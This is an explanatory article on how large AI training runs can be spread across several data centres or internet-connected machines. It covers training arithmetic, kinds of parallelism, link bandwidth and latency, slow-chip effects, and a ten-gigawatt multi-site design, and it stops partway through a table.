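# Pooling Computing Power Across Data Centres for Large-Scale AI Training

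## What a training run does and what pooling its hardware can mean

Pooling computing power means making AI chips in several places work as one larger resource. An AI chip is a processor for the arithmetic of AI models, such as an Nvidia GPU, a Google TPU or a Huawei Ascend. The largest training runs use tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips for weeks or months. Developers have traditionally put all the chips for a run at one site (a data centre or campus with a shared local network), and most would still prefer to. But a single site can run short of electricity or chips, so some developers now train one model across several sites. Start-ups have trained smaller models on volunteers' graphics cards over the internet, and some governments want to link their countries' data centres into national networks.

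How useful pooled hardware is for a training run depends on what data the chips must send one another and how long they can wait for it.

### One step of training

A language model is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training is the search for good values for these parameters.

A training run uses text, which software first cuts into tokens (words or pieces of words). *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) puts the average English token at about four characters. Its running example is Dante's *Divine Comedy*, whose roughly 100,000 words come to about 125,000 tokens.

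A step begins with a batch, the set of tokens that the model processes before its parameters change. The batch passes through the model layer by layer (the forward pass), and at each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training software compares these predictions with the actual next tokens and computes the loss, a number that is high when the right tokens got low probabilities. In the backward pass, the software works from the last layer to the first and calculates how the loss would change if each parameter moved a little. These results, one number per parameter, make up the gradient. The optimiser, a fixed rule for turning gradients into changes, then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the next batch goes in.

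A batch can contain millions of tokens. OpenAI's GPT-3 used about 3.2 million tokens per batch, which Avesani and colleagues convert into 26 copies of the *Divine Comedy*. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives a maximum of 94.4 million tokens, or some 750 copies, for the Chinese developer DeepSeek's V4-Pro model. DeepSeek trained that model on 33 trillion tokens, which would take about 350,000 steps at the maximum batch size. The run took more steps than that because the early batches were smaller.

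The steps have to happen in order because each one starts from the parameters the previous one produced, so two sites cannot run different steps at the same time. Within a step, however, different chips can process different parts of the batch. In data parallelism, the simplest of several ways to divide the work, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model, processes its own share of the batch, and combines its gradients with those of the other groups before the update. The main network traffic is then one gradient per step, with one number for each model parameter.

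### Counting the arithmetic

Analysts measure the size of a training run in FLOP, or floating-point operations: single additions or multiplications of numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. For language models there is a handy rule,

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $C$ is the total in FLOP, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) contains an early statement of it, and an appendix to OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), shows where the 6 comes from. In the forward pass each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2. The backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward pass, because it needs two sets of derivatives, one for the parameters and one for the intermediate results that pass between layers. That makes another 4.

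V4-Pro is a good example because it is easy to get wrong. It is a mixture-of-experts model: many of its parameters sit in specialised sub-networks, and each token goes through only a few of them. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters in total but uses 49 billion for any one token. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates the carbon emissions of training, puts the active parameters into the formula for such models, and that is the sensible choice, since the idle ones do no arithmetic. So

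$$6 \times (49\times10^{9}) \times (33\times10^{12}) \approx 9.7\times10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

Anyone who used the total by mistake would get an answer about 33 times too high.

A batch contains tens of millions of tokens, and practically every sub-network processes some of them, so the gradient still has entries for all 1.6 trillion parameters. At two bytes per entry, that is 3.2 terabytes per step. A mixture-of-experts model therefore greatly reduces arithmetic but does not reduce traffic by the same proportion, which is a problem when training over a slow link.

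The rule of six is approximate because it leaves out part of the computation for attention, the mechanism by which the model relates each token to earlier ones. That part grows with the length of the text. According to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, the omission is small as long as the text, in tokens, is shorter than about twelve times the model's width (the number of values that represent each token inside it). V4-Pro has a width of 7,168, so the limit is near 86,000 tokens. DeepSeek trained it on sequences of 4,000 tokens, then 16,000, 64,000 and finally a million. Only the last stage is clearly over the limit, and the model's compressed form of attention reduces the error there.

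FLOP can also be counted from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed, and the fraction of that speed they achieve. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow developers to use either method. One worked example in the guidelines is a model that needed 370,000 hours of chip time on Nvidia H100s, which have a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second. Assuming the chips achieved half of that speed, the total is $6.5\times10^{23}$ FLOP.

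Run backwards, the same sum shows why training needs so many chips. On those assumptions a single H100 would take about 620 years to do V4-Pro's pretraining. Ten thousand of them would take 23 days, or 38 if they achieved 30% of peak instead of 50%. (This is only an illustration of scale, and says nothing about which chips DeepSeek had.)

Pretraining runs this loop over a huge stock of existing text. Reinforcement learning usually comes afterwards. The model generates rollouts, or attempts at tasks such as mathematics problems. A program or another model scores them, and the optimiser makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Serving means running the finished model for users without changing its parameters. The rule of six fits pretraining best. Generating text, whether as a rollout or for a user, takes only forward passes, at about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token.

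### Bandwidth and latency

Bandwidth is how much data a link carries per second. Latency is how long a signal takes to cross the link, however little data it carries. The two have different causes and remedies, though people often call both "speed".

Pushing V4-Pro's 3.2-terabyte gradient into a 10-terabit-per-second link between two sites 1,000 km apart takes about 2.6 seconds. With ten such links in parallel, it takes 0.26 seconds. The owner can keep adding bandwidth by lighting more fibres and installing more switches, as long as there is money to pay for them.

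None of that reduces latency. Light in ordinary glass fibre travels at about two thirds of its speed in a vacuum, or 5 microseconds per kilometre according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* A signal therefore takes 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 km and 10 for a round trip, however much data the link carries. Real cables are also longer than the straight-line distance between sites, which adds to the delay. The one partial remedy is hollow-core fibre, in which light travels through air. Microsoft has developed a type that carries light 47% faster than glass does, which would cut the 5 milliseconds to about 3.4. Light in a vacuum would take 3.3, so almost no further reduction is possible.

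How much network delay slows training depends on how often the chips have to wait for a reply. Suppose a training step takes five seconds. One round trip of 10 milliseconds per step adds a negligible 0.2%. If the chips had to wait for a thousand round trips in each step, the same link would add ten seconds per step and triple the length of the run. Extra bandwidth would not reduce the delay in either case.

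The links used for training vary widely in bandwidth and latency. *AGORA* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the data centre, where conventional training methods assume hundreds of gigabits per second and latencies of a few microseconds, with the public internet, where the project's volunteers had hundreds of megabits per second and round trips of tens to hundreds of milliseconds. The volunteers' links therefore had about a thousandth of the bandwidth and delays at least several thousand times as long. Dedicated fibre between a company's own sites can match a data centre's bandwidth, but it is expensive and its latency still increases with distance.

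### Three things called pooling

In multi-site training, a single run uses two or more sites, usually under one owner and connected by dedicated links. For example, Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs in one building, but trained Llama 4 on more than 100,000 across several (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026, *ScaleAcross Explorer*). It split the Llama 4 work between buildings by data parallelism, and 11.3% of the network traffic crossed from one building to another. Delays between buildings were fairly short, with 99% of messages arriving within 85 microseconds, compared with 40 microseconds inside a building.

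Job scheduling is more modest. It sends each whole job to a site with room for it, and the sites never work on the same run. Meta does this too. Choudhury, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *MAST*, describe a scheduler that places training jobs, and the data they need, across tens of regions. Before Meta had it, engineers chose a region by hand, and in the most overloaded one the high-priority jobs wanted 2.63 times as many GPUs as the region had. With the scheduler the ratio fell to 0.98. That is a large gain for no new GPUs, but every job still ran inside one region, and Choudhury and colleagues call the performance of a job split between regions "unacceptable". (Meta's later work has overtaken that verdict for separate buildings, at least with methods designed for the purpose.)

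In internet-pooled training, many owners contribute hardware to one run over ordinary internet connections. Avraham and colleagues used this method to train Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens in 40 days. The 330 contributing machines were mostly consumer GPUs, whose owners could join and leave when they liked. By the rule of six, the run took about $2.6\times10^{22}$ FLOP, or roughly 1/375 of V4-Pro's pretraining. No single contributor's machine could have completed the Pluralis-8B run in a reasonable time.

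If an owner has ten sites with 10,000 chips each, a good scheduler can keep all 100,000 chips busy and finish many more jobs per year, but no single job can use more than 10,000 chips. Joining the sites into one run makes all 100,000 chips available to a single model, though some capacity is lost while the sites wait for one another. Only multi-site and internet-pooled training raise the limit on the size of a model. Job scheduling increases the amount of work done within that limit, which may well be what the owner needs.

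Readers of an announcement about pooled computing power need to know whether chips in different places contribute to the same model's updates during the same run. Announcements often leave this unclear, and the vocabulary is ambiguous. The full title of the MAST paper contains the words "ML Training across Geo-Distributed Datacenters", which could easily be misread as describing one run over many sites. "Distributed training" usually means only training on many chips, possibly all in one room. "Decentralized" is even more ambiguous, since Epoch AI uses it for a hypothetical company with 23 sites and its own fibre, while Avraham and colleagues use it for strangers' GPUs on home connections. A network's total chips or FLOP per second doesn't show whether its sites train together either, because the total can include machines that have never exchanged a gradient.

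### Why anyone goes to the trouble

Large developers most often cite electricity as their reason for pooling data centres. A site can draw only what the local grid and its own generators supply, and Li and colleagues expect the next generation of training runs to need more power than single sites can deliver. Epoch AI looked for spare capacity at American gas-fired power plants and found at most about 800 megawatts at any one plant. It also cites projections of training clusters that draw 10,000 megawatts by the end of the decade.

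Sometimes the hardware is already scattered. Meta bought its machines gradually, as needs arose, and Choudhury and colleagues found that this left GPUs, CPUs and storage spread very unevenly across its regions. Outside the big companies, accelerators are far more scattered, across universities, small firms and people's homes.

Chips are also scarce. A developer who can't get enough in one place may have to use what several places can offer, often chips of different types and ages. Pooling doesn't increase the supply of chips, though. A pool can at most deliver the combined computing power of its chips, and it delivers less when they have to wait for one another.

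## Which parts of training need tightly connected chips

How long chips wait for one another depends mostly on how the developer divides the model among them. Data parallelism alone requires every chip to hold a full copy of the model, and large models don't fit. Meta's Llama 3 405B has 405 billion parameters, which take up 810 GB at two bytes each. The H100s that trained it have 80 GB of memory each, and they also had to hold gradients, the optimiser's data and intermediate results. According to Meta's report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), each copy of the model was spread across 128 GPUs during the main part of training, and the whole job used 128 copies on 16,384 GPUs.

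Splitting one copy of the model across 128 chips creates much more traffic than combining the copies' gradients, and most of that traffic has to arrive quickly. Developers have four common ways to split a copy, and large runs usually combine several of them with data parallelism.

### What the chips send one another

Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic inside each layer across chips. A layer consists mainly of large matrices of parameters, which the model multiplies by each token's vector (the list of numbers that represents the token). Each chip holds a slice of every matrix and works on the same tokens as the other chips, so it computes only part of each result. The chips then perform an all-reduce, an exchange that gives every chip the sum of all the chips' numbers. A layer's two main blocks are attention and a feed-forward block that processes each token separately. Each block needs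 one all-reduce in the forward pass and one in the backward pass, which makes four per layer. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training*, point out that chips typically can't do other work during these exchanges, because the next calculation needs the sum. They count six per layer when the software saves memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them in the backward pass.

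Expert parallelism, which applies only to mixture-of-experts models, puts the specialised sub-networks, or experts, on different chips. A small gate network picks experts for each token as the model runs. The chips send the token's vector to the chips that hold those experts, which then send back the results. Both transfers are all-to-all exchanges, in which every chip may send different data to every other chip. An expert layer needs two of these exchanges in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, and software can hide only part of the delay behind other work. Nobody can plan this traffic exactly because it depends on the gate's choices, but it does become more regular during training. When Li, Liu and colleagues trained a small mixture-of-experts model, the load on different pairs of GPUs evened out over the first 500 steps.

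Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips a run of consecutive layers, called a stage. A stage finishes its layers and sends one vector per token to the next stage. In the backward pass, gradients of the same size travel the other way. To keep every stage busy, the software cuts the batch into microbatches and feeds them in one after another, so a stage can send one microbatch while it works on the next. Stages still idle at the start of a step, when the first microbatch has not reached them, and again at the end. With $p$ stages and $m$ microbatches, the idle share of the step is

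$$\frac{p-1}{p-1+m},$$

which for 16 stages and 16 microbatches comes to 48%. Meta reduced this by giving each group of chips several separate runs of layers instead of one long one. With $v$ runs per group the idle share falls by a factor of about $v$, but the number of transfers rises by the same factor. That's a good trade inside a data centre and a doubtful one over a slow link.

Context parallelism splits a long sequence of text so that each chip handles some of its tokens. The chips can work separately except in attention, where each token needs the keys and values (two vectors per token that attention compares and combines) of the tokens before it. In Llama 3's training, the chips gathered all the keys and values for a sequence in every layer and had to wait for them before calculating attention. The wait was short, partly because Llama 3 405B has 128 attention heads but only 8 sets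 of keys and values, which together are an eighth of the size of the tokens' full vectors. The computation for attention also grows with the square of the sequence length, while the transfers grow only in proportion to it. Meta used this method for the long-text stage of training, with sequences of up to 131,072 tokens split over 16 groups of chips.

Data parallelism needs one exchange of gradients per step. Most large runs now use a sharded form, in which the chips also divide the parameters and optimiser data among themselves and fetch the parameters they lack shortly before they need them. Both kinds of transfer can overlap with computation. The backward pass starts at the last layer, so that layer's gradients can travel while the chips work on earlier layers. Li and colleagues, who described Meta's Llama 4 runs, report that only the first layer's exchange has no computation to overlap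 with.

Meta therefore put tensor parallelism inside the server for Llama 3, then context, pipeline and data parallelism at increasing distances. For Llama 4, data parallelism linked the buildings, pipelines ran between the zones of a building (parts with their own layer of switches), and tensor, context and expert parallelism stayed within a zone. Avraham and colleagues report that DeepSeek instead left out tensor parallelism for DeepSeek-V3, spread the experts over 64 GPUs and limited how many servers each token could be sent to. It did this because its hardware had reduced bandwidth inside each server.

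### How fast the links are

Inside a server or rack, Nvidia's chips communicate over NVLink, a short-range connection separate from the data centre's network. Nvidia lists its bandwidth per GPU as 900 GB per second for the Hopper generation (which includes the H100), 1,800 for Blackwell and 3,600 for Rubin. NVLink connects 8 GPUs on Hopper and up to 72 on Blackwell and Rubin. The bandwidth figures add both directions together, as Converge Digest's *NVLink 6 Becomes the Backbone of Rubin Rack Scale AI Architecture* states for Blackwell, so a Rubin GPU can send 1,800 GB per second and receive the same amount.

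To send data outside its rack, each GPU uses a network card and several layers of switches. Llama 3's network gave each GPU 400 gigabits per second. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) describes Blackwell clusters with 800, of which about 770 reached the application in a test. Rubin has 1,600, according to WWT's *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform*. NVLink, the link inside the rack, is much faster, but vendors state its speed in bytes and network speeds in bits, which makes the gap look smaller than it is. Converted to bits and counted in one direction, NVLink's speeds for the three generations are 3,600, 7,200 and 14,400 gigabits per second. Both NVLink and network speeds have quadrupled, and NVLink has been nine times as fast as the network in every generation.

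The tightly connected group can be larger than a rack. Google joins up to 9,600 of its TPU 8t chips into one "superpod", and a second network connects more than 134,000 of these chips in a data centre, according to StorageReview's *Google Announces TPU 8t Sunfish and TPU 8i Zebrafish*.

Bandwidth per chip between sites depends on how much fibre the owner has lit, so there is no standard figure. Engineers usually give an oversubscription ratio instead, which compares the capacity of the outgoing links with what all the chips behind them could send at once. Li and colleagues put it at 1:3 or worse between buildings and worse than 1:8 between regions. Chips with 400-gigabit cards behind a 1:8 link would get 50 gigabits per second each if they all sent at once.

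Latency rises much more steeply. Araujo and colleagues measured a one-way latency of 5.1 microseconds between GPUs under the same switch and 6.5 microseconds between GPUs connected through a second layer of switches. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Meta's larger network, latency is 7 times as high between racks as between two GPUs in one rack, 15 times as high between zones and 30 times as high between buildings. At 1,000 km, latency is at least 5,000 microseconds, more than 700 times the 6.5 microseconds that Araujo and colleagues measured.

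### The traffic of one training step

Llama 3 405B is a good worked example because Meta published its dimensions. The model has 126 layers and a width of 16,384, and for most of the run it trained on sequences of 8,192 tokens with 16-bit numbers. Each layer has about 3.2 billion parameters, so the layers hold about 402 billion of the 405 billion, and the vocabulary tables hold the rest. In a batch of "16 million" tokens, 128 copies of the model each processed 16 sequences, for a total of 2,048 sequences or 16.8 million tokens.

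The vectors for one sequence take up

$$8{,}192 \times 16{,}384 \times 2\ \text{bytes} \approx 0.27\ \text{GB}.$$

Tensor parallelism performs an all-reduce on that amount four times per layer. Meta's report mentions that the main stage needed no recomputation, so four is the right number here, and

$$4 \times 126 \times 0.268\ \text{GB} \approx 135\ \text{GB per sequence},$$

or about 277 TB per step for 2,048 sequences.

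The gradient contains 405 billion numbers. Meta combined gradients in 32-bit numbers to avoid rounding problems, so the gradient took up 1.6 TB, compared with 0.8 TB at 16 bits. Sending out the updated parameters at 16 bits adds 0.8 TB. One boundary between two pipeline stages carries 0.27 GB per sequence forwards and the same amount backwards, for a total of 1.1 TB per step.

These amounts are payloads, meaning the size of the data that the chips have to combine or pass on. Avesani and colleagues distinguish the payload from the traffic on the wires, which also depends on the method of exchange. In the common ring method, the chips pass pieces of the data around a circle, and each of $n$ chips sends $2(n-1)/n$ times the payload, or 1.75 times for a tensor group of eight.

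Each GPU handled about 8 layers and 16 sequences per step, so it sent roughly 237 GB for tensor parallelism, 19 GB for data parallelism and 1 GB for the pipeline (more if each group handles several runs of layers). Tensor parallelism therefore made up about 92% of what each GPU sent. Li, Liu and colleagues measured over 99% on models of 39 to 145 billion parameters, but they had few GPUs and in most experiments ran only two copies of a model, which kept the gradient traffic low. Their tests ranged from GeForce GPUs on ordinary PCIe connections to Hopper GPUs on NVLink, and tensor parallelism took up 10% to 45% of each step's time.

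At the 400 trillion FLOP per second per GPU that Meta reports, 16,384 GPUs take about 6.2 seconds to do the arithmetic for one training step. An H100 needs half a second to send 237 GB over NVLink at full speed. Sending the same data through its network card would take 4.7 seconds, during which the GPU could do little else. This is why Meta kept each tensor group inside one eight-GPU server.

When a developer divides the run between two sites, tensor traffic on the link between them is about 170 times as large as data-parallel traffic, compared with 12 times as large when measured per chip. Suppose the link carries 10 terabits per second. If half of each tensor group is at each site, each site has to send the other 277 TB of partial results in every step, which takes 3.7 minutes. If each site holds whole copies of the model, it first adds up its own gradients, so only one gradient's worth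 of data crosses in each direction, however many copies there are. That takes 1.3 seconds and can mostly overlap with computation. If one site holds the early layers and the other holds the later ones, 0.55 TB crosses in each direction, in under half a second.

### Waiting in sequence

Even with enough fibre for 277 TB per step, the tensor split would be slow over a long distance, because a sequence passes through 504 all-reduces, and each depends on the result of the previous one.

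In principle, two sites 1,000 km apart could swap partial results in 5 milliseconds. In practice the sender usually waits first. Si and colleagues explain that the receiver sends a short message when it has memory ready, and only then does the data set off. That makes a full round trip of 10 milliseconds, so

$$504 \times 10\ \text{ms} \approx 5\ \text{seconds per sequence}.$$

Pipeline stages work on different sequences at the same time, but this does little to spread out the delay here. Each chip has only a sixteenth of the layers but processes 16 sequences per step, so it still goes through 504 exchanges, which lengthen the step from 6.2 seconds to more than 11. The ring method would be even slower, since its data makes several trips per all-reduce. The same 504 round trips take about 7 milliseconds over the 6.5-microsecond connection inside a cluster.

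Chips wait much less often with the other two splits. They can exchange gradients for many layers at once while the backward pass continues. In a pipeline, the first microbatch reaches the distant stage 5 milliseconds late and the last gradient returns 5 milliseconds late. If enough microbatches are in transit to keep both sides busy in between, these delays are small compared with a step of several seconds.

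### Why larger models suit pipelines

Pipelines also become easier to stretch as models grow. Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues (2023), in *SWARM Parallelism*, called this the square-cube law, after the rule in physics that an object's volume grows faster than its surface. They imagine a pipeline in which every stage multiplies an $n \times n$ matrix of data by an $n \times n$ matrix of parameters. The multiplication takes about $n^3$ operations, while the result that goes to the next stage has only $n^2$ numbers. The amount of arithmetic per number sent is therefore proportional to

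$$\frac{n^3}{n^2} = n.$$

If $n$ doubles, each stage does eight times the work and sends four times the data, so it spends twice as long computing per byte sent. The ratio also roughly doubles in a real language model when the width doubles and the number of tokens stays fixed, because most of the arithmetic in a layer quadruples while the data leaving it doubles.

Ryabinin and colleagues tested this on Nvidia V100 GPUs with connections of 500 megabits per second, about what a good home line provides. They placed one layer on each of 12 servers. The GPUs were busy 82% of the time with layers as wide as GPT-3's (12,288), 32% with a width of 4,096, and 18% with the small layers of BERT, a language model from 2018. With a round-trip delay of 100 milliseconds, typical between continents, these figures fell to 60%, 15% and 3%.

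The experiment is old, and its percentages don't carry over to current hardware. An H100's peak speed is about nine times a V100's, so it would finish the same layer much sooner and need roughly nine times the bandwidth to stay equally busy. No upgrade would shorten the 100-millisecond delay. The proportionality still holds. A developer can also do more arithmetic per transfer by putting more layers in each stage or compressing the vectors. Ryabinin and colleagues did both in another test and reached 90% with a width of only 4,096.

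The law also applies to tensor parallelism, but it's not much use there. Ryabinin and colleagues calculated that tensor splitting over 500 megabits per second would become practical only with layers more than 65,000 units wide, four times the width of Llama 3 405B. Data parallelism doesn't benefit from larger models, because the gradient and the arithmetic, at 6 FLOP per parameter per token, both grow in proportion to the number of parameters. Its ratio of arithmetic to communication improves with larger batches, because each copy processes more tokens before it exchanges gradients.

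Mixture-of-experts models complicate this, because extra experts enlarge the gradient but add hardly any arithmetic. Li and colleagues give approximate formulas for how many parameters per layer the copies have to synchronise. For a model of width $H$ with a feed-forward block of width $F$, it is

$$4H^2 + 3HF,$$

and with $E$ experts of width $F_e$ it becomes

$$4H^2 + 3HF_eE.$$

The second term grows in proportion to the number of experts, but a pipeline stage still sends one vector per token however many experts it contains.

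For the same batch size, DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 33 times as much gradient traffic per unit of arithmetic as a model without experts. Its batches are up to 5.6 times as large as Llama 3's, which reduces the gap to about six times Llama 3's traffic per unit of arithmetic. V4-Pro also needs all-to-all exchanges, which have to stay on fast links. Owners of distant sites may therefore do better to divide such a model by layers than to keep a copy at each site, as Meta's tests between clusters suggest.

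### One late chip

All the calculations so far assume that every chip finishes on time. In synchronous training, all copies of the model must finish a step before any starts the next. An all-reduce is complete only when the last chip's numbers have arrived, so one slow chip delays all the others.

In a large run, at least one chip is nearly always slow. If each chip had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being late in a given step, independently of the others, a run on 16,384 chips would have at least one late chip in 81% of its steps. With 100,000 chips, practically every step would have one.

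Araujo and colleagues report that during one of OpenAI's production runs on about 50,000 GPUs, a faulty optical part on a switch made connections drop and return repeatedly for a minute. The fault affected only three network cards, each of which still had three of its four connections, but the whole job's throughput fell by about 25% until the fault cleared. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes cases in which a single slow chip held back thousands of others and was hard to find because the problem looked like slow communication to the operators. When all the chips wait together, the data centre's power draw can change by tens of megawatts at once.

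A chip that fails outright usually stops the run. With tensor or pipeline parallelism, neighbouring chips need its part of the model for their next calculation. With data parallelism, the other copies have the same parameters and could in theory carry on, but standard communication software works from a fixed list of participants. As Avraham and colleagues explain, the exchange between copies stalls until it times out, and then the job aborts. In runs of this size, operators routinely have to replace the machine and restart everything from the last checkpoint, a saved state of the model, losing the work done since.

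Since faults are unavoidable, developers try to stop small ones from delaying the whole training run. OpenAI and several hardware companies designed a network protocol called Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC) to do this. Older protocols typically send all the packets of a transfer along one path so that they arrive in order. Two large transfers can then collide on the same link while other links are idle, and a broken link can delay or crash the run. MRC spreads the packets of each transfer over hundreds of paths. Every packet carries the memory address where its contents belong, so the order of arrival doesn't matter. If a packet goes missing, the network card stops using that path, resends the packet on another, and tests the old path in the background until it works again.

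The network's layout also helps. Each card can have eight 100-gigabit connections to eight parallel networks instead of one 800-gigabit connection. A switch with 64 fast ports then becomes a switch with 512 slower ones, so two layers of switches can connect about 131,000 GPUs, where the conventional design needs three or four. Fewer layers mean less delay and fewer parts that can break. OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) reports that routing around a failure takes microseconds, compared with seconds or even tens of seconds on a conventional network. The company uses MRC in all its largest clusters of Nvidia GB200 (Blackwell) chips. In one run on 75,000 GPUs, a switch stopped forwarding packets and had to restart, but throughput dipped only briefly.

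MRC still leaves some single points of failure. If the optical part on a GPU's network card stops working, the card loses all its connections and the job fails. MRC also can't reduce the delay between distant sites.

The table shows how far apart chips can be in synchronous training, for each kind of splitting, before they spend much of their time waiting. The limits are approximate and depend on the model and how much fibre the owner has.

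| Kind of splitting | What the chips send | How often | Can they compute meanwhile? | Distance it tolerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor | Partial results for every token | Four times per layer | Rarely | One server or rack |
| Expert | Token vectors, to the chosen experts and back | Four times per expert layer | Partly | A rack or neighbouring racks |
| Context | Keys and values | In every layer | Little, but the wait is short | Neighbouring racks in one building |
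| Pipeline | One vector per token, and later its gradient | Once each way per microbatch at each boundary | Mostly, with enough microbatches | A whole site; distant sites if each stage has enough arithmetic |
| Data | Gradients and updated parameters | Once per step | Mostly | Several buildings; distant sites with enough bandwidth |

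## Keeping distant sites in step over dedicated fibre

In synchronous multi-site training, each site holds whole copies of the model and, at every step, waits for the sum of all the sites' gradients. This keeps the copies identical and, apart from small rounding differences, produces the same model as if one data centre had processed the whole batch. Engineers are reluctant to give up this equivalence. Li and colleagues, working on Meta's training runs, considered only methods that preserve it, so that the teams who tune and debug the models would not have to account for the network.

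*Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* (2026) likewise argues that training should stay as close to synchronous as possible, but warns that a naive version over long links leaves chips idle far too much of the time. The idle time depends on how long each exchange takes and how long the training step containing it lasts.

### Adding up gradients around a ring

The usual way to sum the gradients is a ring all-reduce. With three sites, A, B and C, each site cuts its gradient into three pieces. In the first round, A sends piece 1 to B, B sends piece 2 to C, and C sends piece 3 to A. Each receiver adds the incoming numbers to its own version of that piece. In the second round, each site passes on its new sum, after which C has the complete sum for piece 1, A for piece 2 and B for piece 3. Two more rounds carry these complete sums around the ring until every site has all three.

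With $n$ sites in the ring, there are $2(n-1)$ rounds, and every site sends $1/n$ of a gradient in each, so its total stays under two gradients however many sites there are. Patarasuk and Yuan proved that if only the participants do the adding, at least one of them must send this much, a result that *Bandwidth Optimal Pipeline Schedule for Collective Communication* (2023) restates. The ring's weakness is that its delay grows in proportion to the number of participants, as *The Big Send-off* (2025) points out. To get around both limits, *Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* proposes that programmable chips inside the network add up the gradients in transit and send copies of the result back to every site.

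The time for one exchange is

$$T = \frac{G}{W} + \frac{d}{v},$$

where $G$ is the data that each link has to carry in one direction, $W$ is the link's bandwidth, $d$ is the distance that signals have to cover one hop after another, and $v$ is their speed, about 200,000 km per second in glass. In the ring above, $d$ is nearly two full laps.

### How long a step can last

An exchange that takes a fifth of a second adds little delay if the step lasts a minute. The owner could lengthen the steps by putting more tokens in each batch, which would also reduce the number of exchanges, but this helps only up to a point. The gradient is an average over the batch, so a larger batch makes it a more accurate estimate of the best direction. Once the estimate is good enough, extra tokens barely improve it, and the model needs almost as many steps as before while each step takes more computation.

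The critical batch size marks the point where these diminishing returns set in. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, define it with two minimums: $D_{\min}$, the fewest tokens that can bring a model to a given loss, and $S_{\min}$, the fewest steps that can do so with enormous batches. With batch size $B$, the run needs

$$D = D_{\min}\left(1+\frac{B}{B_{\text{crit}}}\right)\ \text{tokens and}\quad S = S_{\min}\left(1+\frac{B_{\text{crit}}}{B}\right)\ \text{steps}.$$

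At the critical batch size, training needs twice the minimum number of both tokens and steps. With a batch a fifth that size, it needs only 20% more tokens than the minimum, but six times the minimum number of steps.

A run that has to process $D$ tokens before a deadline takes $D/B$ steps, so each can last at most

$$t = \frac{\text{length of the run}\times B}{D}.$$

Bergsma and colleagues trained around 400 models and found that the critical batch size depends on the amount of data and hardly at all on the size of the model. Converted to tokens, their fit is roughly

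$$B_{\text{crit}} \approx 96.5\, D_{\min}^{0.462}.$$

Doubling the data therefore raises the critical size by only 38%. To meet the same deadline, each step must be about 31% shorter, which leaves less time for exchanges.

This law has decent support at moderate scale. Zhang and colleagues used a different training method and found an exponent of 0.47. Bergsma and colleagues also checked the law against an older effort to train BERT quickly. For that amount of data, they predict a critical size of about 12 million tokens, and the BERT team saw no further speed-up when it increased the size from 8.4 to 16.8 million.

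Extrapolating the law to much larger runs is riskier, because the largest run behind it used about 0.55 trillion tokens. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the critical batch size directly on OLMo, a family of open models. They restarted training from saved checkpoints with different batch sizes and compared the loss after 2 billion tokens. The critical size rose quickly early in training and then levelled off near 17 million tokens, for models of both 1 and 7 billion parameters. They still think it grows with the amount of data, but aren't sure their curve would produce the square-root-like law.

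For OLMo's planned 600 billion training tokens, the law gives a critical batch size of about 27 million tokens, which is not far from the OLMo result. At 2,000 trillion training tokens, the two results could differ greatly. DeepSeek's largest batch for V4-Pro suggests that the critical batch size keeps growing, at least up to a point. That batch, 94.4 million tokens, is well above the OLMo plateau and a little over half of what the law gives for 33 trillion training tokens. However, a developer's choice of batch size isn't a measurement of the critical batch size.

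### Epoch AI's ten-gigawatt design

In 2025 Epoch AI applied this reasoning to a hypothetical run drawing 10 gigawatts, more than the largest power plant in the United States can supply. It picked 23 gas-fired plants in the eastern half of the country, each with roughly 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and imagined a data centre near each one, with 4,800 km of fibre connecting the sites in a ring. The sites would hold about 51,000 racks of Nvidia Blackwell chips, or 3.7 million GPUs. Running at 30% of peak speed, the GPUs could do $5\times10^{28}$ FLOP in 100 days, enough to train a mixture-of-experts model with 72 trillion parameters (4 trillion active per token) on 2,000 trillion tokens.

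For that much data, the law of Bergsma and colleagues gives a critical batch size of 1.1 billion tokens. At that batch size, the run takes about 1.8 million steps of 4.8 seconds each. Epoch AI wanted each exchange to take no more than 5% of a step, or about 250 milliseconds, so that communication would add at most five days to the 100-day run even if none of it overlapped with computation.

Its ring works in both directions at once. For each piece of the gradient, partial sums travel towards one site from both sides, and the total travels back out the same way. That takes 22 rounds instead of 44, the signals make only one lap, and each link carries about one gradient each way. At 16 bits per parameter the gradient is 1.15 petabits (a petabit is a thousand terabits). With links of 6 petabits per second,

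$$T = \frac{1.15}{6} + \frac{4{,}800}{200{,}000} \approx 0.192 + 0.024 = 0.216\ \text{seconds}.$$

Epoch AI rounds this to 220 milliseconds. A stricter calculation gives about 207, because each link carries only 22/23 of the gradient. An ordinary one-way ring on the same links would take about 410 milliseconds and miss the target.

So the arithmetic holds, but some of the assumptions behind it matter much more than others, as the table shows. The table keeps the 100 days and 2,000 trillion tokens and, like Epoch AI, assumes no overlap.

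| Change to the design | Exchange | Step | Exchange as a share of the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 s | 4.8 s | 4.5% |
| Ring twice as long | 0.24 s | 4.8 s | 5.1% |
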